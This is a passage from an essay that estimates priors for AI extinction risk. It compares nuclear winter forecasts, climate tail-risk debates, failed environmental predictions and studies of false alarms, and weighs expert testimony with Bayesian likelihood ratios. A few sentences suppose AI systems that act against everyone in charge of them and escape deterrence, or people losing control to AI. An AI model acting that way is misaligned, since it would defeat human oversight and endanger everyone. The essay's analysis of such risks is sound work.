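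Each side accuses the other of political motives. Palladium blames activist scientists who wanted to frighten world leaders. Ross points out that many of the critics work for the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, which stand to gain from a larger arsenal. Sagan (1996), in *The Demon-Haunted World*, agreed that much of the debate was politically driven. These motives are a reason to check both sides' work, but they don't affect how high smoke rises. More than forty years after the first warning, it is still unclear whether nuclear winter is a false alarm. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

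Even if the theory is right, it mainly predicts famine. The National Academies give no death toll, but *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*, a post on the blog energyskeptic, reports that other researchers have estimated between one and five billion deaths. Five billion deaths would be by far the worst disaster in history, but about three billion people would still be alive. To argue that extinction would follow, someone would have to show that no group anywhere could store, grow or catch enough food to last until the sky cleared. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, about one-fifteenth of the same group's figure for a war that killed a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster put it at 0.074%, about one fifty-fourth of the superforecasters' figure for such a war.

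### How closely AI resembles the bomb

In both the nuclear and AI cases, the technology is new, some of the people who understand it best are giving the warnings, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. The atomic scientists were right that other countries would soon have the bomb, but Snow, who also knew the science, was wrong about how soon one would go off. Technical knowledge helped much more in predicting when other countries would have the bomb than when one would go off, which depended on what governments and soldiers would do. People who build AI may likewise be better at predicting what their systems will be able to do than how those systems will affect the world.

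Using the tournament's nuclear forecasts unadjusted as the prior for AI would put the chance of extinction by 2100 between about 0.07% and 0.55%. That is far higher than the record of religious prophecy would support, but well below Freitas-Groff's average of 3.94% over fifty years for threatening inventions. The range rests on forecasters' opinions because there is no record of past nuclear wars from which to calculate a frequency.

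Two differences between nuclear weapons and AI are reasons to set a lower prior for AI. Everyone who warned of nuclear war after August 1945 could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas no AI system has destroyed a city or done anything comparable. Scientists also better understand how nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe. Physicists can calculate the blast from a bomb, and atmospheric scientists can study wildfire smoke to check one step in the argument for nuclear winter. The argument that AI will kill everyone depends on the goals and abilities of systems that nobody has yet built, so researchers can check fewer of its steps in advance.

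However, the nuclear record may offer little reassurance about AI, because people control nuclear weapons. They choose the targets, and in 1962 and 1983 people such as Arkhipov and Petrov could decide against acting. Deterrence also depends on leaders who want themselves and their countries to survive. The AI extinction claim concerns systems that might act against the wishes of everyone in charge of them and might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation. If such systems are possible, the restraint that helped prevent nuclear war for 81 years would be missing.

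## Do climate and environmental alarms set the right prior?

Climate warnings have a mixed but better-tested record than nuclear warnings, because researchers can compare the Earth's temperature with earlier forecasts but can't score a warning about a nuclear war that hasn't happened. Climate scientists project how much the world will warm. Some economists and risk researchers study *tail risk*, the severe but unlikely outcomes, such as warming of 10°C. Some campaigners claim that climate change will soon bring down civilisation or kill everyone. The prior would be high if it were based on the scientists' projections, but close to zero if it were based on the campaigners' claims that gave a date.

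### Fifty years of temperature projections

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. A projection can go wrong because the model misrepresents the climate, or because its makers misjudged future emissions, which depend on economies and governments. The researchers therefore ran two tests. The first compared projected and observed warming over time. The second compared warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause. They expressed this as the warming implied by a doubling of carbon dioxide:

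implied warming = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

Here 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling.

| Test | Consistent with observations | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

The best-known miss came from the NASA scientist James Hansen, whose 1988 projections featured in testimony to the US Congress. The scenario he called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario rose 27% faster than it actually did, mainly because he expected more methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that include those blamed for damaging the ozone layer. After adjusting for this, the scenario still overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about a fifth, which is within the margin of error.

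Some of the early successes involved luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time oceans take to absorb heat, so they responded too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors partly cancelled. Still, the modellers predicted warming when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so they could easily have been wrong. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting no change, the 17 projections averaged 0.69. One member of the team works at the institute that produced Hansen's model, but RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, provides the data and code to check the result.

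The test covers only average surface temperature over a few decades. It doesn't show that anyone can predict how many people warming will kill or whether societies will collapse. Its success rate of 10 or 14 out of 17 is therefore not the chance that a scientific warning of catastrophe is right.

### Weitzman's argument about the tail

The economist Martin Weitzman thought his profession concentrated on the likely outcomes and neglected the worst ones. Weitzman (2011), *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, begins with how far the atmosphere has moved outside its past range. For 800,000 years, carbon dioxide stayed between about 180 and 300 parts per million. It had passed 390 when he wrote, and it is now above 420. It had also risen by 25 parts per million in the previous ten years, an increase that had never before occurred within 1,000 years.

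*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and a best estimate of 3°C, but it could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman fitted two curves to the same two points, a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. One was a bell curve, which has a *thin tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls very quickly. The other was a Pareto curve, which has a *fat tail*, meaning that this probability falls much more slowly. On the Pareto curve he fitted, the chance of exceeding a given level of warming is only about eight times the chance of exceeding twice that level.

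| Climate sensitivity above | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The curves agree about ordinary outcomes, yet at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000.

Weitzman expected fat tails wherever people are unsure of the probabilities themselves. Suppose sensitivity follows a bell curve centred on 3°C, but nobody knows whether its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1°C or 2°C. If the standard deviation were known to be 1.5°C, the chance of a sensitivity above 9°C would be about 1 in 32,000. Averaging the two curves gives about 1 in 1,500, almost all of it from the wider curve. Past data do little to show which curve is right, because extreme events are too rare.

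Weitzman found it hard to believe that 10°C of warming would reduce world output by only 19%, the result of extending a standard economic model to that temperature. With that loss, an economy that would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries would reach 44 times its current size instead of 55 times. He cited research suggesting that, after 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could at times kill a person within about six hours. Even so, he thought the human species might survive 10°C of warming.

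The last step multiplies the probability of each outcome by its harm and adds up the results to get the expected loss. If doubling the temperature divides the probability by eight but multiplies the harm by sixteen, each doubling adds more to the total than the one before, and the total has no limit. If the harm only quadruples, the additions shrink and the total is finite. Weitzman's *dismal theorem* gives conditions under which the expected loss is unlimited. A cost-benefit analysis then depends almost entirely on the extreme end of the curve, which people know least about.

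### Should people pay anything to avoid a tiny risk?

William Nordhaus, whose economic model Weitzman had criticised, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem leads to implausible conclusions because it treats the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. If deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion, for example, Weitzman's assumptions imply that the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰ or far smaller. Societies accept tiny risks of total disaster when removing them would be ruinous. If the loss is enormous but finite, the theorem's infinite result no longer follows.

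Nordhaus also disputed the probability of extreme warming. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) averaged the upper limits from 22 studies and added an allowance for methane and carbon dioxide that warming might release from soils and the seabed. This gave a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually bring more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called such figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Nordhaus objected that averaging the limits gives a study with ten observations as much weight as one with 10,000, and ignores that combining independent studies narrows the range.

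Nordhaus thought a cut-off of about 12°C was safe, based on 400,000 years of Antarctic ice. A simple comparison of carbon dioxide and temperature in the ice suggests about 11°C of warming per doubling, which overstates the gas's effect because warming also releases carbon dioxide. He also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found their tail too thin to produce the infinite result, unless people were unusually averse to risk. This check is weaker because none of those countries had experienced anything like 10°C of global warming.

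In his later article, Weitzman called infinity a side show. Economists can get a finite answer by cutting off the tail at any point they like, but the answer depends on where they cut. He compared the choice to that of a homeowner who has two equally credible advisers, one recommending full fire insurance and the other none. The owner shouldn't decide by tossing a coin, because an uninsured fire costs far more than an unnecessary premium.

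Nordhaus was right that the expected loss need not be infinite, though a finite estimate is still sensitive to guesses about the tail, as Weitzman correctly argued. Weitzman's argument is about how much to spend on a danger whose probability is poorly known. It doesn't make the danger more probable, so anyone who applies it to AI still has to estimate the probability of extinction from other evidence.

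### How research narrowed the range

In 2021 the IPCC gave climate sensitivity a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. That leaves about a 5% chance that it exceeds 5°C, compared with 11% on Weitzman's fat-tailed curve. Fitting the same kind of curve to a median of 3°C and the new 5% figure cuts the chance of more than 10°C from 1.4% to about 0.2%. A bell curve fitted to the same two points would make that chance about 500,000 times smaller, so the estimate still depends on the shape of the tail.

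The range narrowed because scientists combined different kinds of evidence. A 2020 review led by the climate scientist Steven Sherwood used studies of clouds and other feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Sensitivity could be very high only if all three kinds of evidence were wrong in the same direction. The IPCC also judged it very unlikely that frozen methane deposits, one of Weitzman's main worries, would noticeably add to emissions this century.

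Expected emissions have fallen too. The highest scenario in the IPCC's 2021 report led to about 4.4°C of warming by the end of the century. The scientists choosing scenarios for the next round of climate models regard emissions that high as implausible, because renewable energy has become cheap, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C. The old warnings helped bring about those policies, and so made the warming they predicted less likely.

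Extreme warming is still possible. In 2025 Hansen and several colleagues argued for a climate sensitivity of about 4.5°C, above the IPCC's likely range, and satellite measurements published that year counted against the lowest estimates. Researchers have also studied the likelihood of severe warming more than its effects on societies. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, called human extinction from climate change a dangerously neglected subject. It proposed studying how famine, extreme weather, war and disease might combine, but gave no probability of extinction. Critics replied in the same journal that researchers had, if anything, focused too much on implausibly high emissions.

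In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change over the next century at about 1 in 1,000. This figure is his judgment, and it includes outcomes short of extinction.

### Campaigners with a date

A few people have given much more extreme warnings. In November 2016 the American ecologist Guy McPherson said he could not imagine that any humans would be alive in ten years. His deadline falls in November 2026, and more than eight billion people are alive. In 2018 Jem Bendell, a British professor of sustainability, wrote that in his reading of the evidence, collapse was inevitable, catastrophe probable and extinction possible. His paper became popular with activists, but climate scientists disputed his reading.

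In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Headlines soon gave humanity twelve years to avoid catastrophe, and some activists and politicians spoke as if the world would end when this policy deadline passed. Landau-Taylor describes the same loss of caveats in earlier technological scares.

The argument over such language resumed in October 2025, when Bill Gates published an essay criticising a "doomsday view" of climate change. He wrote that warming would do serious harm, above all in poor countries, but would not end humanity. Some climate scientists answered that he had set up a false choice between cutting emissions and helping the poor. Donald Trump treated the essay as an admission that climate change was a hoax, which Gates had never suggested. Gates's position is compatible with the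 IPCC's projections, because they do not predict human extinction. For the same reason, McPherson's failed prediction is not evidence against them.

### Famine and exhausted mines

Older environmental warnings concerned food and raw materials. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, and the death rate fell. New varieties of wheat and rice, along with fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests faster than the population grew.

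In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended *The Population Bomb*, arguing that its scenarios were never meant as predictions and that hunger had killed a great many people since 1968. They thought its worst flaw was that it was too optimistic about the future. Their first defence applies to the book's imagined scenarios but not to its flat prediction of famines in the 1970s. They also could not say that the warning prevented those famines, because the book had said that nothing could.

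In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues also bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. All five became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich paid. He would have won in many other decades, so the result is weak evidence about scarcity, but he deserves some credit for making a checkable claim.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to score. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model of the world economy and concluded that if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years. The most probable result would be a sudden fall in population and industry. That deadline is 2072, so the main claim hasn't failed. Critics prefer to cite a table in which gold runs out after nine years and oil after twenty. The table assumed that use would keep growing exponentially and that nobody would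 find new reserves. Another column assumed five times the known reserves and gave 29 years for gold and 50 for oil. Those dates have passed as well, but *The Limits to Growth* used the table to illustrate how quickly rising use exhausts a fixed stock.

Defenders of the book point to studies by Graham Turner in 2008 and Gaya Herrington in 2021, which found that world data had stayed close to some of its scenarios. But until about 2020, the scenarios that end in collapse look much like the ones that don't. The match is therefore about as probable whether or not collapse is coming, a likelihood ratio close to 1. Economists, including Nordhaus, raised the more basic objection that models of this kind largely left out how people respond to prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes.

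### Four false alarms out of 88

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. (Steffen Foss Hansen is not the climate scientist.) The four were the 1976 American plan to vaccinate everyone against swine flu, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food to kill germs, and extra planting to guard against a maize disease that didn't return.

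A case counted as a *regulatory false positive* only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, takes high confidence to mean at least 67%. By these rules, about a third of the 88 cases were real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. Some of the rest didn't count because they had never led to regulation. For example, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but no authority had restricted the vaccine.

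The swine flu case shows how reasonable a false alarm can look at the time. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, it had killed a soldier at an army base, and officials believed that new strains had always caused major epidemics. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans were vaccinated and some died as a result.

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the attempt to count false positives but rejected the criteria. He objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proof of cause. A risk that doesn't exist could pass as real by these standards, which might explain why they found so few false positives.

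Cox has a good point, and including unsettled cases in the total adds to the problem. Counting only the roughly 29 real risks and the four accepted false positives raises the share of false positives from 4.5% to about 12%. Unsettled cases can also change category. Hansen and Tickner listed the health risks of mobile phones as undecided, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer.

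Even with perfect criteria, the sample couldn't provide a base rate for false warnings. The researchers searched for phrases such as "false alarms" and "over-regulation", and a handful of critical books and articles supplied most of the cases. The result therefore measures how often accusations of false alarm meet a strict definition. If 100 of 1,000 warnings were false in one world and 600 in another, critics could still publicise 88 cases in each, and investigators could confirm four in each. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are rare compared with *false negatives*, real dangers that authorities ignored. But the agency's first volume had collected false negatives on purpose, so the two counts can't be compared as shares of all warnings.

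### What people feared and what they did about it

The Y2K bug arose because many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Some people now remember the warnings as a hoax, while others think engineers prevented a disaster.

Engineers could set a computer's clock to the last second of 1999 and see what broke, so they knew the fault was real. Sceptics note that countries which did little also had little trouble, but many of them relied less on computers, and they benefited from software that others had repaired. Unrepaired programs did fail, as warned, but the prediction that society would break down despite the repairs was wrong. Nobody knows how bad things would have been without the repairs.

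*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 essay, defends past alarms more broadly. It argues that people who feared new inventions and customs often foresaw the effects correctly, and that later generations dismiss them because values have changed. People now recite less poetry from memory, sing together less and seldom let children roam alone, all of which would have saddened their ancestors. Readers objected that a decline in singing is not an apocalypse, and that the essay had cherry-picked warnings that came true. Opponents of the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, for example, had wrongly expected it to spread satanism.

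The objections are sound, and the essay offers little support for extinction claims, since extinction would leave no later generation to hold different values. It is more relevant to the warning that people will lose control of their affairs to AI. People who grew up letting machines make most decisions might see nothing wrong with it and remember the warning as a false alarm, even though it had come true.

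### Which climate warnings does the AI claim resemble?

Forecasts of AI capabilities resemble temperature projections because people can check them within a few years. But mainstream climate scientists rarely make extinction claims, so we can learn little from their success about how often such claims are right.

The AI extinction claim is closest to the arguments about climate tail risk, because both concern an outcome far outside experience that nobody can yet rule out. Weitzman and Nordhaus both noticed the likeness. Weitzman listed "runaway rogue computers" among the other possible global catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". Predictions that AI is certain to kill everyone by a stated year are closer to McPherson's.

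Ord's figure for climate change would give AI a prior of 0.1%, within the range of 0.07% to 0.55% from the nuclear forecasts. But the climate figure is low for reasons particular to climate. Physics limits how far the planet can warm, the worst effects would take centuries, and some regions would probably stay habitable. None of this applies to a machine that might act against people, and Ord put the risk from AI at 10%. Climate scientists could narrow their range because ice cores, clouds and past climates all provide evidence about the same physical quantity. Researchers have no comparable record of superhuman AI, so a prior drawn from climate tail risk should cover a much wider range than the climate estimates do.

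## How far should the messengers' credentials and reasonableness move the estimate?

Many people judge the AI extinction claim by who is making it. They raise their estimate because eminent scientists believe it, or because the believers they have met are clever and polite. Such a warning is testimony, and Bayes' rule applies to it just as it does to a smoke alarm. The likelihood ratio is the chance that people like this would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that they would give it if the danger were not real.

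Even well-informed people can give testimony with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Some experts on infectious disease say that governments are badly prepared for a pandemic. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a blogger who picks shares for a living remarks that one would expect to hear such complaints however well governments had prepared. If so, the complaints are no evidence of how prepared governments are, even if they are true.

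Intelligence counts only so far as it changes how much more likely someone is to warn of a real danger than an imaginary one. Clever people notice real dangers that others miss, but they are also good at building persuasive cases for imaginary ones. Someone who would warn of 90% of real dangers and 45% of imaginary ones is twice as likely to warn of a real one. A less intelligent colleague who would warn of 20% and 10% has the same ratio, so a warning from either deserves the same weight. Reasonableness is evidence when it means looking for objections and admitting mistakes, because people who do that probably raise fewer false alarms. A pleasant tone counts less than intelligence does. It is evidence only if pleasant people are more often right, which nobody has shown for warnings of catastrophe.

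### Ten witnesses and one argument

Suppose the prior is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and ten experts each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2. If they reached their views independently, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds become 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If all ten rely on one argument that nine of them accepted without checking, only the first warning counts. The odds are then 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%.

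| How the ten experts reached their view | Combined ratio | Probability from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|
| Each worked independently | 1,024 | 91% |
| One worked alone, and each of the others adds a ratio of 1.2 | 10.3 | 9.4% |
| They rely on three independent arguments | 8 | 7.5% |
| They all rely on one argument | 2 | 2.0% |

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second opinion adds anything. If X gives a warning and Y agrees, then:

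ratio for both = ratio for X × (chance that Y agrees with X if X is right ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if X is wrong)

The second factor is 1 for followers who must agree with their leader, and also for someone who agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong.

A second person who accepts an argument adds evidence if they considered objections that the first person missed and would probably have rejected the argument if one of those objections had succeeded. Experts who all cite the same few books about AI can therefore provide more evidence than one expert would, provided that some of them looked hard for a flaw. The same applies to sceptics, who may be repeating one another.

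Counting the people on each side can therefore give the wrong answer. A hundred people who rely on one argument with a likelihood ratio of 2 carry less weight than four sceptics who investigated independently and whose denials each have a ratio of 1/2. The combined ratio is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8, which favours the sceptics.

### Who joins a field, and who gains

People who already fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it. Imagine that 1,000 students read an argument that some technology is dangerous. It persuades 100 of them if the danger is imaginary and 200 if it is real. Half of the persuaded students go on to study the danger, along with 1% of the rest. If the danger is imaginary, the new field has 59 members, of whom 50, or 85%, are worried. If it is real, the field has 108 members, of whom 100, or 93%, are worried.

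The worry of a student picked at random from the original 1,000 is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. A worried member of the field knows far more, but the ratio is only about 1.1 because almost everyone who joins is worried in either case. Better evidence would come from people chosen without regard to their opinions and then paid to study the subject.

Selection also works in the other direction. Someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone may refuse to help build it, so the people who do build it will tend to be optimists. A warning from one of them would then deserve more weight than one from someone who joined the field out of fear.

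Money has similar effects. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have funded studies of their more promising drugs. But a favourable conclusion is clearly weaker evidence when the drug's maker paid for the study.

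A warning is usually stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's own interest. Suppose a company's scientist would speak up about 20% of the real dangers in its products and 2% of the imaginary ones. A warning from the scientist would then be 10 times as likely if the danger were real. A campaigner whose income depends on raising alarms would warn of many more imaginary dangers, so the ratio might be only 1.5. The scientist's silence, however, is weak evidence of safety, because the scientist would stay silent about 80% of real dangers and 98% of imaginary ones. That ratio is about 0.82, which would lower a 10% estimate only to about 8%.

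It is often unclear whether a warning serves the speaker's interest. A company that says its product might end the world could frighten off customers, but it could also impress investors or win rules that burden smaller rivals. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who was selling direct current, warned that alternating current was deadly. His interest made his word weak evidence, but he had a point, because high-voltage wires above the streets of New York had killed several people.

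People who dismiss dangers have interests too. Hansen and Tickner point to leaked documents showing that some companies recruited reputable scientists to call on if anyone linked their products to a hazard. Bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice. Goldman gives the example of researchers who habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders because they all compete for funding. A layperson who consults more members of such a field will hear the same exaggeration from each of them.

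### Five kinds of evidence for a layperson

Goldman was asking how people who can't assess a subject themselves can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence they might use:

| Evidence | Why it may help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One expert may answer every objection while the other fails to | A practised debater can seem better informed |
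| Agreement from other experts | Independent experts may have checked the claim | They may be following a leader |
| Ratings and credentials | Established experts have vouched for a person's training | They may share the same mistakes |
| Interests and biases | An expert with no stake has less reason to mislead | A whole field may have the same bias |
| Past record | A layperson can see whether earlier predictions came true | Many experts have no record on similar questions |

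Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best of his five sources of evidence. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who has repeatedly been right about such things has shown an ability that laypeople can recognise without sharing it. Nobody can build a record of correct extinction predictions, so for AI the nearest substitute is a record of correct intermediate predictions. Even a good record of that kind may be weak evidence about the final step to extinction, as the nuclear scientists' forecasts showed.

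The five criteria rest on philosophical argument and a few examples. Goldman calls his paper exploratory and did not test the criteria on any set of warnings. Applying them may also take some of the expertise that laypeople lack. For example, a layperson who doesn't understand one expert's objection will find it hard to tell whether another expert has answered it.

### A checklist built from warnings that came true

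In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both served on the staff of the US National Security Council, examined seven disasters that some expert had predicted to little effect, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima tsunami and Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. From the features these cases shared, they made a checklist for finding the next such warning, which they call the *Cassandra Coefficient* after the princess in Greek myth who foresaw the fall of Troy but was never believed. According to Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, the checklist has 24 factors, which the user weighs by judgment because there is no formula.

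The factors concern the person giving the warning, the decision makers, the danger and the critics. Clarke told Big Think that the person matters most. The people he studied were recognised experts who relied on data, had typically never predicted a disaster before, and felt a personal duty to speak. Some became strident when nobody listened, so he doesn't hold an abrasive manner against them. He also looks at whether critics say what is wrong with the data or just reject the conclusion.

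Most of these traits sound sensible, but all seven warnings were right, so the cases can show only how often people with true warnings have the traits. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often people with false warnings have them. If nine in ten people who raise false alarms are also data-driven experts with a sense of duty, the traits barely help to distinguish true warnings from false ones. Ehrlich, whose predicted famines never came, was a respected biologist who cited figures and felt obliged to warn the public. A careful user of the checklist might mark him down because his research was mainly on butterflies, but only a test on many false warnings could show how often the checklist would catch such cases.

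Bayesian Investor also complains that the book gives failed warnings little attention. One of the book's heroes foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but thousands of equally competent people are always warning that something is wrong with one company or another, and the reviewer ignores most of them. When the reviewer applied the checklist to Madoff, a case the book had used to build it, the warnings about him came out as a fairly low priority. Clarke and Eddy might well have scored the case differently, which suggests that two careful users can reach different answers.

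The checklist also mixes signs that a warning is true with signs that people will ignore it. Two of its factors are that the event has never happened before and that nobody is clearly responsible for preventing it. Both help explain why officials fail to act, but they are at least as common among imaginary dangers as among real ones. Clarke and Eddy applied the checklist to seven current warnings, including Yudkowsky's about AI, and left readers to decide which to believe. AI scores highly for being unprecedented, but that is no reason to think Yudkowsky's warning is correct.

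### A test that included false alarms

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied false warnings alongside true ones. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, describes how he used later scientific findings to judge warnings from 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled the cases in 1977, when it was still unclear whether many of the warnings were true, so Mazur had less opportunity to pick cases that suited his conclusion.

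A warning's source was the best predictor of whether it was valid. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were valid more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they appeared when few other health scares were in the news, but the amount of publicity they received made no difference.

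Some invented numbers that fit Mazur's totals illustrate how much a warning's source might move the estimate. Suppose 15 of the 31 warnings came from ordinary research, and that 12 of those 15 were valid, compared with 6 of the other 16. A scientific source then appears in 12 of the 18 valid cases and 3 of the 13 invalid ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. That would raise a prior of 1% to about 2.8%, so a scientific source is useful evidence but far from enough to make an improbable claim probable.

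The rule has exceptions. Rachel Carson was a writer with scientific training, not a researcher at an institution, when she correctly warned in 1962 that the pesticide DDT harmed wildlife. None of Mazur's cases involved human extinction, so his overall rate of 58% can't be used to estimate how often extinction claims are right. His study supports the narrower conclusion that the source of a warning matters and publicity doesn't.

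### Scientists who warned about their own field

People who want to give the messengers more weight can build a reference class around them. The obvious one consists of scientists and engineers who warned about dangers from their own field:

| Warning | Claim | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | An explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that burned the whole atmosphere | Physicists calculated that the reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it | False alarm: the first test, in 1945, did not ignite the air |
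| CFCs, 1974 | Gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would thin the ozone layer | Researchers measured the chemistry, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica | Real danger: governments agreed to cut production in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bacteria with spliced genes might spread new diseases | Biologists paused some experiments, then tested the risks under containment | No known outbreak, and authorities relaxed most of the rules |
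| Self-replicating nanotechnology, 1986 | Tiny machines that copied themselves might consume the living world | Chemists disputed whether anyone could build them | Untested |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade immune systems and spread unchecked | Biologists are still studying the risk | Untested |

Scientists have more or less settled three of the warnings, and one of those was about a real danger. From a uniform prior, that record gives an estimate of (1 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 40%. But neither the ozone warning nor biologists' cautious 1974 request for a pause was an extinction claim. Three of the five warnings involved harm on the scale of extinction, and of those three, scientists have settled only the fear about the atmosphere, which was false. One failure and no successes gives 33%, which comes mostly from the uniform prior.

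These cases are on the list because they are famous, not because they are a representative sample, and the ozone warning is famous partly because it was right. Nobody has counted the times a scientist worried about an experiment, did a calculation and forgot about it, and including them would lower the success rate. Some of the cases are also hard to score. The physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues to investigate whether the atmosphere could ignite, and the biologists asked for time to find out whether there was a danger. Counting either as a failed prediction would penalise scientists for asking a sensible question.

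In 2008 some outsiders warned that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. One of two people who sued in Hawaii to stop it had a minor in physics and had worked in nuclear medicine. Physicists rejected the warning, replying that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and much denser stars with even greater energy for billions of years without destroying them. The collider has since run for years without harm.

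The physicists at the laboratory were hardly neutral, since they had spent years building the machine. Their reassurance deserved trust mainly because they had published an argument that physicists elsewhere could check. Physicists could also test the fear about the atmosphere by calculation before the explosion. Neither comparison fits AI well, because specialists disagree about the danger and nobody has a calculation that settles it.

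### Counting the credentials once

A person can use the messengers' credentials to choose a narrower reference class or to update a broad one, but not both, as with the imaginary town's flood warnings. In the invented numbers for Mazur's study, 58% of all warnings were valid. Updating that rate by the ratio of 2.9 for a scientific source gives 80%, which is also the share of warnings from scientific sources that were valid. Applying the ratio again to the 80% would count the credentials twice and give 92%.

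It is easy to count the messengers' credentials twice when estimating AI risk. Someone might reject the comparison with prophets because the AI warning comes from scientists, choose scientists' warnings as the reference class, and then raise the estimate again because these scientists are especially distinguished. Only what makes them more reliable than the other scientists in the class can justify the second increase. Freitas-Groff's class of threatening inventions contains no information about who warned of what, so anyone who starts there can count the credentials in full.

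The argument and the testimony can overlap in the same way. A reader who has examined an argument as carefully as the experts did, and updated on it, should give little further weight to the fact that it also convinced the experts.

A combined ratio of between 2 and 10 seems reasonable for the testimony that AI could cause extinction, because the people who give it share much of their reasoning. This range is a judgment, and the opinions of experts who reject the claim need separate ratios, below 1. On its own, the supporting testimony would raise the climate-based prior of 0.1% to between 0.2% and 1%, and Freitas-Groff's 3.94% to between about 8% and 29%.

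### How low should the bar be?

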